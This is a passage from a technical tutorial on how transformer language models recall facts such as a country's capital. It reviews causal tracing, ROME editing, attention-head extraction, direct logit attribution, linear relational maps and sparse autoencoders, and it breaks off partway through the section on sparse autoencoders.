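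Adding noise produces vectors that never occurred in training, so the model may behave unusually on them. Replacing France with Poland avoids this problem but measures something narrower, because the swap doesn't remove information that the two countries share.

### Editing a fact doesn't show where it was stored

Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs store facts, and tested this by rewriting one. They treat the second matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a table that turns a key vector for the subject into a value vector with information about it. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they take the key $k_*$ from the model's activations on the name, search for a value $v_*$ that makes the model output "Paris", and change the matrix to

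$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying the new matrix by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$, estimated from the keys in Wikipedia text, keeps the change to other keys small. The method, ROME, made GPT-2 XL produce the new answer in 99.8% of cases on a question benchmark.

The success of these edits seemed to confirm the tracing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit at that layer. They scored success as the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise, so an edit that raises it from 2% to 99% scores 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

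Editing generally did not work better where tracing located a fact. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default in GPT-J, the tracing effect and edit success had a slight negative correlation of −0.13, and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Tracing also placed many facts outside the layers that people usually edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

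ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. Most of the 94.7% probably reflects ROME's failure at the last layer. It fails there because it changes the MLP's output at the subject's position, and no attention head remains after the last layer to carry that change to the final token.

But the result still undermines the original argument, because if an edit works at almost any layer, its success at layer 6 is no evidence that the fact was stored there. An edit adds a vector strong enough to override the old answer, and it can do that before, at or after the place where the model retrieves that answer. Hase and colleagues report the same lack of connection between tracing results and edit success for other editing methods, models and datasets. The two were related when they made the edit resemble tracing,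 by training the layer to restore the correct answer from a noised subject. Even then, the choice of layer predicted edit success far better than the tracing results did.

So tracing is evidence about which activations matter when the model processes a prompt. It isn't a map of which parameters to change.

### Enrichment, relation, extraction

Geva and colleagues followed the information from the subject to the final token in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 facts per model that the model completed correctly. They describe three steps:

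1. Early MLPs enrich the vector at the subject's last token with many associated attributes.
2. Information about the relation reaches the final token.
3. Attention heads at the final token use that information to extract the right attribute from the subject's vector.

For the first step, they applied the logit lens to the subject's last token and took the 50 highest-ranked tokens. They then measured what share of these occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. When they set the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero, the share fell by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

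The measure counts associations, which needn't be facts. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". An enriched vector at "France" would probably favour "Paris" along with many other tokens, some of which would be wrong answers to any question about France.

The knockouts provide evidence about the second and third steps. Blocking attention from the final token to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60% in relative terms. Blocking attention to all the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45% in earlier layers. So information about the relation reaches the final token before information about the subject.

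Part of these drops is unrelated to facts, because GPT-style models put a lot of attention on the first token of any text, and blocking that token hurts predictions whatever the word is. When Geva and colleagues left the first position open, the drop from blocking the subject was at most 40%, and the two steps still happened in the same order. The first token in "The capital of France is" is "The", so a knockout of the relation that also blocks "The" would exaggerate the importance of "capital".

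To see what the attention heads contribute, Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to the combined attention output at the final token in each layer. In 68% of the queries in GPT-2 XL and 77% in GPT-J, the top token in at least one layer was the answer the model gave. For MLP outputs, the figures were only 31% and 41%. When a head extracted the answer, that answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads weren't just copying the vector's top-ranked word. But for nearly a third of the queries in GPT-2 XL, no attention output had the answer on top, so this account doesn't cover every fact.

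Some heads have such associations in their weights. A head in layer 36 of GPT-2 XL maps "Korea" to "Seoul", "Japanese" to "Tokyo" and "Norwegian" to "Oslo". It also maps "Vietnamese" to "Thai" and "Israelis" to "Jewish", so it stores geographical and ethnic associations in general rather than capitals specifically.

A narrower study by Google DeepMind's interpretability team supports the same picture and identifies the components involved. The team studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football, using 1,500 athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport more than 50% probability. They used path patching to replace each component's direct input to the unembedding with its output from a run on an athlete who plays a different sport. Only a few heads and MLPs mattered, and the most important heads mostly attended to the last token of the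 athlete's name.

One of them, head 20 in layer 16, was enough to read off the sport. The team built a classifier without any training by multiplying the head's weight matrix by the unembedding vectors of the three sports. It picked the correct sport for 98% of the athletes when applied to the vector at the end of the name. The sport was already readable at that position by layer 6, with about 90% accuracy. Removing attention from layer 2 onwards reduced accuracy only slightly, so MLPs alone could look up the sport once the first two layers had combined the parts of the name. Choosing among three sports is easier than naming a capital, but the model again looks up the fact early, at the name, and extracts it later, as in Geva and colleagues' account.

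### Does the vector at "France" already reflect the question?

In "The capital of France is", "capital" comes before "France", so the MLPs at "France" could retrieve "Paris" specifically, rather than general facts about France. They couldn't in "France's capital is", where "capital" comes after "France".

This also matters for knockouts, because in the first wording the relation can still reach "is" through "France" when the direct link from "is" to "capital" is blocked. Geva and colleagues split their queries by word order and found that the subject's information reached the final token in the same range of layers either way. Blocking the relation hurt the prediction more when the relation came first, which they attributed to the first-position effect.

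Lv and colleagues compared prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is" and "As we all know, France's capital is" in GPT-2 small. The same two attention heads had the largest helpful effect in both versions, and the capital overtook the country at the same layer. GPT-2 small therefore doesn't need a question-specific vector at "France" to find the capital.

The wording did affect how strongly the model favoured a city name. At layer 9, the logit lens gave the country's name up to 50% probability with the capital-first wording but about 5% with the country-first wording, where "located" was the top prediction for nearly all prompts. Adding a worked example before the question, naming another country and its capital, removed the difference. So the country-first wording probably mainly made it less clear what kind of word should come next.

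The athlete study tested the role of context more directly by giving Pythia the name alone, without the prompt that mentions sport. The sport was still readable from the early-layer vector at the end of the name, with only a small loss of accuracy. That suggests the lookup happens whenever the name appears. But a sport is probably the most prominent fact about a professional athlete, while the capital is one of many prominent facts about France. Context may matter more when there are more attributes to choose from.

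### An argument and a function

If attention heads extract "Paris" from the vector at "France", then "Paris" should already be formed when it reaches "is". In another account, the country's name arrives first. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, gave models an example of a country and its capital, then asked for the capital of another country. They applied the logit lens at the final token and found that the country's name became the top prediction first, and the capital replaced it in later layers. They compare this to a function call, in which the model first forms the argument, France, and then applies a function, "get_capital".

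In the cases they describe, the model applies the function by adding a vector, usually the output of an MLP. They took the output of the layer-19 MLP in GPT-2 Medium from a prompt whose answer was Warsaw and added it to the residual stream in a prompt about China, which promoted "Beijing". They studied models from 124 million to 176 billion parameters and included other tasks, such as putting a verb in the past tense. The effect was weaker in GPT-J.

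The method's name refers to word2vec, a 2013 system that learned one vector per word. In its best-known example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was roughly the vector for "queen". The equivalent here is "Warsaw" − "Poland" + "China" ≈ "Beijing".

But a vector that works for every country can't contain the capital of any of them. Apart from normalization, adding it changes each token's score by a fixed amount whatever the country is. Take these scores before the update:

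| Prompt | Country's name | "Paris" | "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Italy | 10 | 4 | 8 |

An update that lowers country names by 3 and raises capitals by 2 puts "Paris" first in the France run, with 10 against 7, and "Rome" first in the Italy run. Because it raises both capitals by the same amount, the difference between Paris and Rome must already be in the stream when the update is added, or later layers must produce it. In this account, the function turns "something about France, with Paris among its associations" into "a capital", and the knowledge that France goes with Paris comes from elsewhere.

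A later paper, *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025), argues that word2vec-style arithmetic works only within a semantic subspace, a set of directions that represent meaning. According to the paper, much of the information in an activation has nothing to do with meaning. The vector for "boat", for example, also has to represent that the word starts with "b" and is in lower case. In the full space, "Warsaw" − "Poland" + "France" would also combine the spellings of the three names, which doesn't help find "Paris".

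### The route through GPT-2 small

Lv and colleagues worked out the function-call account component by component. Their main experiments use GPT-2 small and 225 prompts, made by putting 15 countries into each of 15 templates. They number the model's layers and heads from 0. As in Merullo and colleagues' experiments, the logit lens at "is" showed the country's name before the capital. The country's name became noticeable at layer 9, and the capital overtook it at layer 10.

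They path-patched every head along its direct route to the last vector. L9H8 (head 8 in layer 9) and L10H0 had by far the largest helpful effect. Both attend mainly to the country's name. The more they attended to it, the further their output pointed in the direction of the country's token, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.90, so both copy the name to the final token.

L9H8 also does some of the retrieval. Lv and colleagues applied its weight matrix to the vectors at country names, decoded the results, and found correct capitals among the top five tokens. This produced some capitals even when they used a country's vector straight from the embedding matrix. L10H0 lacks this ability. L10H0 was also active on prompts about who developed a product such as the iPhone, while L9H8 was not.

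To see what the MLPs contribute, Lv and colleagues approximated each MLP's output as a weighted sum of what the layer's heads had written and the stream before them, plus a constant vector:

$$\tilde m^{\ell} = b^{\ell} + \sum_h w^{\ell,h}\, a^{\ell,h} + w^{\ell,r}\, r^{\ell}$$

Here $a^{\ell,h}$ is the output of head $h$, $r^\ell$ is the stream entering the layer, the $w$'s are single numbers, and $b^\ell$ is the same for all 225 prompts. A positive weight means that the MLP amplifies the head's output, and a negative weight means that the MLP partly cancels it. Replacing the real MLPs with these approximations barely changed the answer's average logit, which went from 13.15 to 13.08. The KL divergence between the original and modified models' output distributions was 0.21. The paper calls this minimal, though it is more than half the divergence in the earlier toy example between a model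 that gives "Paris" 95% and a lens that gives it 60%.

L9H8 had the largest weight at layer 9, and Lv and colleagues conclude that the MLP makes this head's output stand out. The weight was only 0.08, though, so the MLP amplified the output by 8%. L9H11 had a weight of −0.64, which means that the MLP cancelled about two thirds of its output. L9H8 seems to stand out mostly because the MLP suppresses the output of other heads in the layer.

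The switch from country to capital happens at the MLP in layer 10. When Lv and colleagues decoded this MLP's output by itself, neither the country nor the capital received any noticeable probability. Their explanation is that the output is nearly perpendicular to both tokens' directions, but the small part of it that lies in the plane of those directions moves the residual stream away from "France" and towards "Paris". For the constant vector $b^{10}$, that part had a cosine similarity of 0.946 with the direction from country to capital, where 1 means the directions are identical.

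The 0.946 match is weaker evidence than it looks. Projecting onto a plane discards everything outside it, so a random vector would score at least that high about one time in ten. The match for the MLP's whole output was 0.361. GPT-2 medium and large gave 0.66 and 0.82 for the constant vector, but those figures come from the best-matching layer of 24 and 36 respectively. The explanation also fails in some cases. In OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta, the MLP at layer 20 moved the stream for England away from "England" and towards "not", but barely towards "London".

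Since $b^{10}$ is the same for every country, it can favour capitals over countries but can't pick the right capital, a limitation it shares with Merullo and colleagues' vector. L9H8 can pick the right one because its output depends on the country. This makes the two accounts easier to reconcile. In GPT-2 small, a head takes the country and some information about its capital from the position of the name, as in Geva and colleagues' extraction step, and an MLP at the final token then pushes the capital ahead of the country.

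### Why "Paris" loses ground at the last layer

In GPT-2 small the capital's probability peaks and then drops sharply. Most heads in the last layer attend to the first token of the prompt, where their weights produce frequent words such as "and" and "a". The last layer's MLP then pushes the stream towards an average of all tokens, weighted by their frequency in the training text. When Lv and colleagues prevented the heads from reading the first position and subtracted the last MLP's constant vector, the average probability of the correct capital rose from 5.5% to 25.9%.

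They call this an anti-overconfidence mechanism, because confident wrong predictions incur a large loss in training. A simpler explanation may be enough: as with "Berlin" in Llama-2-7B, the model has to leave some probability for other normal continuations, such as "not" and "a". Raising the probability of "Paris" makes GPT-2 small better at answering factual questions, but not necessarily better at predicting text.

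Adding examples to the prompt has a similar effect. With one or two examples, the country and capital appeared at layer 8, one layer earlier than without them, and the final drop was smaller. Another head, L8H11, copied the country's name to the final token, and L8H6 attended to the capital in the example. Lv and colleagues suggest that L8H6 helps establish that the answer should be a city.

### What carried over to Llama-2-7B and beyond

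Lv and colleagues repeated the analysis on Llama-2-7B and its chat version, each with 32 layers, and found the same overall sequence. Heads such as L19H8 and L21H15 copied the country to the final token, and the MLPs in layers 19 and 22 moved the stream from country to capital, with cosine similarities between 0.77 and 0.88. This fits the separate logit-lens reading of "The capital of Germany is" in the same model, where "Berlin" first appeared at layer 19.

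In the last layer, the MLP still reduced the probability of the capital, but the heads now increased it, and only one of them attended mostly to the first token. The capital's final probability averaged 29% in the base model and 77% in the chat model, although both retrieved it in much the same way. The training that turned the base model into the chat model seems to have changed mainly how readily it answers with just a city name.

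The head and layer numbers are specific to particular models, so L9H8 shouldn't be expected to play the same role in a current one. Gurnee and colleagues found support in a much larger model for the broader claim that models represent the country separately from the question. They changed which capital Claude Sonnet 4.5 outputs by swapping the J-lens vectors for France and China. Their experiment doesn't identify which components retrieve the capital. Attribution graphs, which link learned features instead of whole heads and MLPs, are one way to trace that retrieval in newer models.

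### A fact or a familiar phrase?

"The capital of France is Paris" is probably one of the most common sentences of its kind, so a model might produce "Paris" the way it completes "Make America Great", by continuing a memorized string of words without retrieving anything about France.

The two processes can look different inside a model. A small, informal replication of causal tracing on GPT-2 XL compared about 40 prompts of three types. It added noise to one token and tracked the layers at which the important information moved from there to the final token:

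| Type of prompt | Example | Layers of the handover (out of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | ".co.uk" | about 7 to 13 |
| Common English phrase | "From Wikipedia, the free encyclopedia" | about 15 to 22 |
| Fact | "The capital city of Wales is called Cardiff" | about 25 to 35 |

A plausible reason is that completing a fixed string requires only the identity of the earlier tokens, which is available at once, while recalling a fact is possible only after the MLPs have enriched the subject's vector. However, the sample is small and the groups differ in other ways. The fixed strings were easier for the model, and the facts usually had more words between the noised token and the end.

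It's unclear which row the France prompt belongs in. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, the handover came late, at layers 9 and 10 of 12 in GPT-2 small and from layer 19 of 32 in Llama-2-7B, which suggests recall. As a fraction of network depth, the handover in GPT-2 small is later than the range for facts in GPT-2 XL, and the handover in Llama-2-7B is within it. But depths are only loosely comparable across models, and these results are averages over 15 countries, so France could be an exception.

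The 15 templates don't settle it either, because they vary only the opening, such as "According to the textbook" or "Don't forget", and all end with the familiar phrase "the capital of X is". The reversed wording, "France's capital is", is better evidence because it breaks up that phrase and the model still relies on the same heads.

Swapping France for Poland can't separate the two explanations, because "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" may be a memorised phrase too. A better test would trace the France prompt alone and compare it with a rarely written wording, such as "The French president's official residence is in the city of". If the information moved to the final token much earlier with the familiar wording, the field's most popular prompt would be a poor example of how models recall facts.

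## Writing the answer as a sum of contributions

The last vector at "is" is the sum of everything the components wrote there, so the logit of "Paris" is also a sum of their contributions. In direct logit attribution, a researcher reads each component's contribution from a single run, whereas patching and knockouts require changing the component. The method amounts to applying the logit lens to one component at a time. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) credits it to nostalgebraist's 2020 post.

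### One term for each head and MLP

Let $x$ be the last vector at "is" and $u$ the unembedding's row for "Paris". As in the logit lens, the final normalization turns $x$ into $\Gamma x / r$, where $r$ is the vector's size. Applying $\Gamma$ to the row instead gives $w = \Gamma u$, and the logit of "Paris" becomes $w \cdot x / r$. Since $x$ is the starting vector $x^0$ plus all head outputs $a^{\ell,h}$ and MLP outputs $m^\ell$,

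$$z_{\text{Paris}} = \frac{w \cdot x^0}{r} + \sum_{\ell,h} \frac{w \cdot a^{\ell,h}}{r} + \sum_{\ell} \frac{w \cdot m^{\ell}}{r}$$

In GPT-2 small this gives 157 terms, again ignoring constants.

The only obstacle is $r$, which depends on the whole vector. Direct logit attribution keeps $r$ fixed at its value from the actual run. Suppose three components have products of 12, 8 and −4 with $w$, and $r$ is 4. The logit is 16/4 = 4, and the first component contributes 12/4 = 3 of it. The method therefore predicts a logit of 1 without that component. But actually removing it might shrink the vector and lower $r$ to 3, and the logit would then be 4/3.

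Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, checked the formula on two open models, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. They added up the terms for the difference between two answers' logits and compared the total with the difference in the model's output. The average error was under 0.05 nats (a difference of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7). They point out that the formula is an identity, so a match shows only that the terms were calculated correctly.

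Since only the gaps between logits affect the probabilities, researchers subtract each term's average over the vocabulary, or compare two tokens. Comparing two tokens can hide part of the computation. For example, a component that promotes capitals in general adds nothing to the gap between "Paris" and "Rome". Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, make this criticism of a well-known study of sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The study measured the gap between "Mary" and "John", so it left out how the model predicts that a name comes next.

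### Splitting a head's term by source token

A head's output is itself a sum over the positions it attends to, so its term splits again:

$$\frac{w \cdot a^{\ell,h}}{r} = \sum_j \frac{\alpha_j^{\ell,h}\; w \cdot (x_j W_{OV}^{\ell,h})}{r}$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the weight on position $j$, and $x_j$ is the normalized vector that the head reads there. For "The capital of France is", each head's term splits into five terms, one per token.

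Chughtai and colleagues introduced this split to separate the effects of heads that use both the subject and the words that ask for an attribute. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", head 15 in layer 22 of Pythia-2.8b adds 1.43 to the logit of "basketball". About 0.40 of that comes from the tokens of Jordan's name and 1.03 from the words that ask for a sport.

The split shows which position the head read, which isn't always where the information came from. In "France has the capital city of", the positions after "France" may already contain information about France when a head reads them, so part of the contribution attributed to the relation can come from the subject.

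### Four mechanisms that add up

Chughtai and colleagues used the split to study factual recall, mainly in Pythia-2.8b, with shorter checks on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other sizes of Pythia. Their prompts cover ten relations, including capitals, sports, leagues, product makers and the countries where landmarks are located. They report 106 prompts, but the subjects they list for each relation add up to 93. They kept only prompts where the correct answer was among the model's top ten tokens, and it was usually the top token.

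For each prompt they also tracked two kinds of wrong answer. For Germany's capital, one kind was other things associated with Germany, such as "Rhine" and "BMW", and the other was answers that would suit another country, such as "London" and "Rome". Four mechanisms turned up:

- Subject heads get more than ten times as much of their contribution from the subject's tokens as from the relation's. They promote things associated with the subject, largely regardless of the question. Head 2 in layer 17 promotes "Italy" and "Rome" when it reads the Colosseum's vector, and "England" and "London" when it reads Stephen Hawking's. Some subject head still promotes "basketball" when the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country.
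- Relation heads have the opposite ratio and promote many possible answers to the question. For "England has the capital city of", the most important one promotes "city", "metropolitan" and "London", but also "Paris", "Delhi" and "Chicago".
- Mixed heads are all those in between. They attend to both parts of the prompt and make both kinds of contribution.
- The MLPs at the final token, taken together, also promote possible answers without favouring the right one. For England's capital their top tokens were "Budapest", "Oslo" and "Birmingham", and "London" wasn't among the first 50.

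Chughtai and colleagues tested whether the outputs of relation heads depend on the subject by swapping those of the top five heads between prompts about different subjects. Average performance didn't drop for sports. For countries, the right answer didn't become less probable, but its lead over the other subject's answer shrank slightly.

Over the whole dataset, subject heads contributed 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These figures leave out several components that lowered the logit, so they are best read as shares of the positive contributions.

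Chughtai and colleagues also removed each mechanism's direct path to the logits but kept its effect on later components. The table gives their results for capitals. The last column converts the loss to the answer's (geometric) average probability, assuming the usual loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability.

| Direct contribution removed | Loss | Implied probability of the capital |
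|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 24% |
| Subject heads | 2.36 | 9% |
| Mixed heads | 2.69 | 7% |
| Relation heads | 4.32 | 1.3% |
| MLPs | 4.55 | 1.1% |

Removing the two mechanisms that hardly depend on the country increased the loss the most. This is because the loss compares the capital with every token in the vocabulary, and without a strong push towards cities, many other words gain probability. A measure that compared only capitals with each other would rank the mechanisms very differently.

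The boundaries between the types of head shift with model size and, as Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge, are partly arbitrary. In Pythia-6.9B, head 6 in layer 26 attends only to the relation but promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers blocked attention from the relation's tokens to the subject's, the head promoted the same set of sports for every player. So the larger model had copied information about the athlete to the word "sport" and its neighbours, and the head read it there. Chughtai and colleagues expect larger models to use more sophisticated circuits in general, so the four shares above may not hold for current models.

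### A toy sum

Take a vocabulary of three words, and let two sources add to their logits:

| | "Paris" | "euro" | "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 |

With only the subject heads, "Paris" ties with "euro" at about 47% each. With only the relation heads, it ties with "Rome", also at about 47% each. With both, "Paris" gets 79%, because the two sets of heads favor different wrong answers. Doubling the strength of the subject heads without adding the relation heads would leave "Paris" tied with "euro", each at just under 50%.

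No component in this example holds the fact that Paris is the capital of France. The subject heads link France to Paris, but they link it just as strongly to the euro. The relation heads respond to "capital" and would do the same if the prompt were about Italy, so the link between France and Paris has to come from the subject's side. GPT-2 small is similar in that L9H8 supplies information that depends on the country, while a later MLP adds a constant contribution that favours capitals in general.

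Chughtai and colleagues call such a sum additive if its parts each help the right answer, differ in what else they promote, and reinforce each other on the right answer, whether or not any part ranks it first. In most of their queries, Geva and colleagues found at least one layer whose attention output ranked the answer first, though a layer's attention output is already a sum over several heads.

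Suppose we add a fourth word, "Lyon", which is both French and a city. If each source adds 2 to it, "Lyon" ties with "Paris". To break the tie in a real model, either the relation heads must add more to capitals than to other cities, or the subject heads must add more to "Paris" than to "Lyon". In Pythia-2.8b, the relation heads and MLPs promoted places like Chicago and Birmingham, which aren't national capitals, so the difference probably comes mostly from the subject heads. That is easy for France, because Paris is by far its most prominent city, but it would fail for Australia if the subject heads added more to "Sydney" than to "Canberra".

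Chughtai and colleagues also think these mechanisms partly explain the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". A head that promotes "Paris" when "France" is in the prompt does not promote "France" when "Paris" is in the prompt. They describe this evidence as indirect.

### A linear map from country to capital

Each subject head multiplies the vector at "France" by a fixed matrix, which is a linear operation. The route from that vector to the answer also goes through softmaxes and MLPs, which aren't linear. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) asked whether the whole route still behaves like a linear map once the relation is fixed.

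Let $s$ be the vector at the subject's last token after some layer, and $F(s)$ the last-layer vector from which the model predicts the answer. Hernandez and colleagues took eight countries $s_i$, computed the Jacobian $J_i$ of $F$ at each, and averaged:

$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_i J_i \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_i \big(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\big)$$

$$\text{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

LRE stands for linear relational embedding. Like the J-lens, an LRE uses an averaged Jacobian, but it averages only over prompts that express a single relation, while the J-lens averages over all sorts of text. The LRE's map comes from the model's own derivatives and isn't trained to give the right capitals.

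With $\beta = 1$ this is the standard first-order approximation. In practice it understates how much the output changes between subjects, by a factor of about four for capitals, so Hernandez and colleagues scaled up $W$, using $\beta = 2.25$ for GPT-J. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, also scale the Jacobian inside $b$, which gives a form that is easier to interpret:

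$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_i F(s_i) + \frac{\beta}{8}\sum_i J_i\,(s - s_i)$$

The first part, called the anchor, is the average output for the eight reference countries, so it is the same whichever country the prompt names. The second part depends on how France differs from the references. If $\beta$ is too small, the anchor dominates and the map gives much the same answer for every country.

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations in GPT-J, with further runs on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B, and scored each map in two ways. Faithfulness is how often its top token matches the model's on new subjects, counting only subjects the model gets right. Causality tests an edit. To turn France into Poland, they solve for the change in $s$ that should move the output from the French one to the Polish one,

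$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger}\,\big(F(s_{\text{Poland}}) - F(s_{\text{France}})\big)$$

where $W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse of $W$ that ignores its weakest directions. They add $\Delta s$ to the vector at "France", and the edit succeeds if the model's top token becomes "Warsaw".

| Relation (GPT-J) | Distinct answers | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's largest city | 24 | 92% | 99% |
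| Country's capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Country's currency | 23 | 58% | 98% |
| Company's headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% |
| Person's father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| Company's CEO | 287 | 6% | 31% |

Faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations, and capitals are among the best cases. In a separate comparison of wordings, the template "The capital of {} is" scored 84% and 94%, and three other templates did about as well. The samples are small, though. Eight of the 24 countries were used to build the map, which left at most 16 to test in each trial.

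Two simpler maps gave much lower faithfulness. One applied the method to the subject's starting vector, before any layer had enriched it. The other added one constant vector to $s$, a method modelled on the vector arithmetic of Merullo and colleagues. The matrix therefore improves faithfulness, at least when the map starts from the subject's position.

The edits are weaker evidence than their scores suggest. Since $\Delta s$ is chosen to produce the Polish output, a successful edit makes the vector at "France" act like the one at "Poland". Swapping the two vectors worked about as well. So the edits show that the map finds directions that matter for the capital, but not that the model computes capitals by anything like one matrix multiplication.

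The map can also recover the true answer when the model's output is wrong. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital city of England is Oslo, and then left a third statement for it to complete. Over 11,891 such prompts, the model's top token was the true answer 2% of the time, while the map, applied to the subject's last mention, ranked the true answer first 54% of the time. So for many of these facts, the vector at the subject still held the true answer even though the model repeated the falsehood.

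### Why some relations fail

GPT-J can name the CEOs of dozens of companies, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the 6%. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the model can't encode such a large range of names linearly at one layer and uses a more complicated process instead.

Rohweder and colleagues found the same contrast in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, with 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for fathers. The first figure includes the countries they used as examples and references, so only eight of the 24 were new. They argue that the difference lies mostly in the subject's vector. Using a Jacobian taken from the neutral prompt "{} is known for", they measured how highly the model's answer ranks in the subject's vector before the question is asked. Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. That would fit the contrast, since Italy may be known partly for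 Rome, but few people are known for their fathers.

The result is weaker in other models. The correlation was 0.43 in GPT-J, and in Qwen3-8B the ordinary logit lens predicted faithfulness better than the new score. A map can also be faithful simply because there are few possible answers, as with the gender of a name. Scoring only the first token inflates some results too. For 54 of 91 people, the model's answer to which university they attended began with "University".

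Even when a map fails, the vector may still contain the answer in linear form. A Jacobian averaged over eight examples may just be a poor way to find the map. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained a linear map for each relation on much more data and recovered attributes well above chance for people, companies, buildings and films.

Rohweder and colleagues also ran the test suggested by the toy example, using 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city and for which the model names both cities correctly. At $\beta = 3$, the linear map produced only 12 of the capitals, so part of its good record on capitals comes from easy countries like France, where the capital is also the largest city. For the other ten, the model must be doing something that the map doesn't capture.

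They then split the map into its parts. The anchor by itself produced none of the 22 capitals. Combined with the subject part from the largest-city map, it produced 12, as many as with its own subject part. This looks a lot like the toy sum, with one part expressing "a capital", another expressing "this country", and the answer appearing only when they are added together. The constant part isn't necessary for every relation. For word forms such as superlatives, *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that the matrix alone does nearly as well.

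### What the terms leave out

Direct terms leave out whatever a head contributes through later components. Gao and Gao measured this indirect contribution in a different task, where Qwen3-4B labels sentences according to examples in its prompt. They replaced the outputs of twenty heads with those from a run with the opposite answer, which moved the gap between the two labels by 1.08 nats. When they kept later heads and MLPs from reacting, the gap moved by only 0.39 nats, so nearly two thirds of these heads' influence was indirect. In Llama-3.2-3B, the same restriction did not reduce the shift, so there is no general correction to apply.

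Terms can also cancel. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a tiny two-head model that chooses between two names. One head promotes both names, and the other promotes the right one while suppressing the wrong one, so the wrong name's contributions roughly cancel in the total. The first head doesn't distinguish between the names, so someone who looked only at that head might dismiss it. Cancellation can also hide the effect of whole groups of components. In Gao and Gao's study of Llama, removing any single head in the upper layers changed the gap by at most 0.12 nats, but removing 24 heads that worked against the answer raised it by 1.90 nats.

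If a researcher removes a component entirely, later ones may compensate. Suppose a head contributes 3 points to the "Paris" logit, and later heads contribute 2 more when it is removed. The logit then drops by only 1. Earlier work had found this kind of self-repair in factual recall, so Chughtai and colleagues cut only the direct paths. The losses they measured show what each contribution adds when everything else stays the same, and may overstate how much worse the model would perform without the component.

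The sum is exact whether or not its terms mean anything. Heads and MLPs are the units that the architecture provides, and one head can serve several unrelated purposes. For example, head 25 in layer 18 of Pythia-2.8b ranked eighth among the mixed heads for sports and countries, but on a broader set of 10,000 prompts it seemed to specialize in transport and consumables. Chughtai and colleagues suspect that it contributes to sports because words like "Golf" name both a car and a game. The same vector also splits exactly along other sets of directions, including those that sparse autoencoders learn.

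## Splitting activations into learned features

A neuron is one of the numbers between an MLP's two matrices, a much smaller unit than a head or a whole MLP. But most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so knowing that a neuron is active on "The capital of France is" reveals little about what it is doing there. Researchers therefore train separate networks to find directions that each stand for one thing, and use these learned features as the units of their explanations.

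### Why neurons have several meanings

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) attributes polysemantic neurons partly to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers and must represent three countries. The model could give France the direction (1, 0), Poland (−0.5, 0.87) and Italy (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The inner product of the activation with a country's direction measures how strongly that country is present. If only France is present, with strength 2, the activation is (2, 0), which gives 2 for France and −1 for each of the others. A threshold at zero removes the negative values, so the overlap between directions causes no error. If France and Poland are both present with strength 2, the activation is (1, 1.74) and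 both measurements drop to 1. Sharing dimensions this way works well only when few concepts are present at once, which is normal in text.

The three directions have meanings, but the two numbers in this activation have none on their own. The second number, for example, is positive for Poland, negative for Italy and zero for France. A researcher who has only the activations must first find the directions.

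### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for such directions by learning to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, describe the version they used on Google's Gemma 2 models. An encoder computes a strength for every feature:

$$a = \text{JumpReLU}_\theta(x W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}})$$

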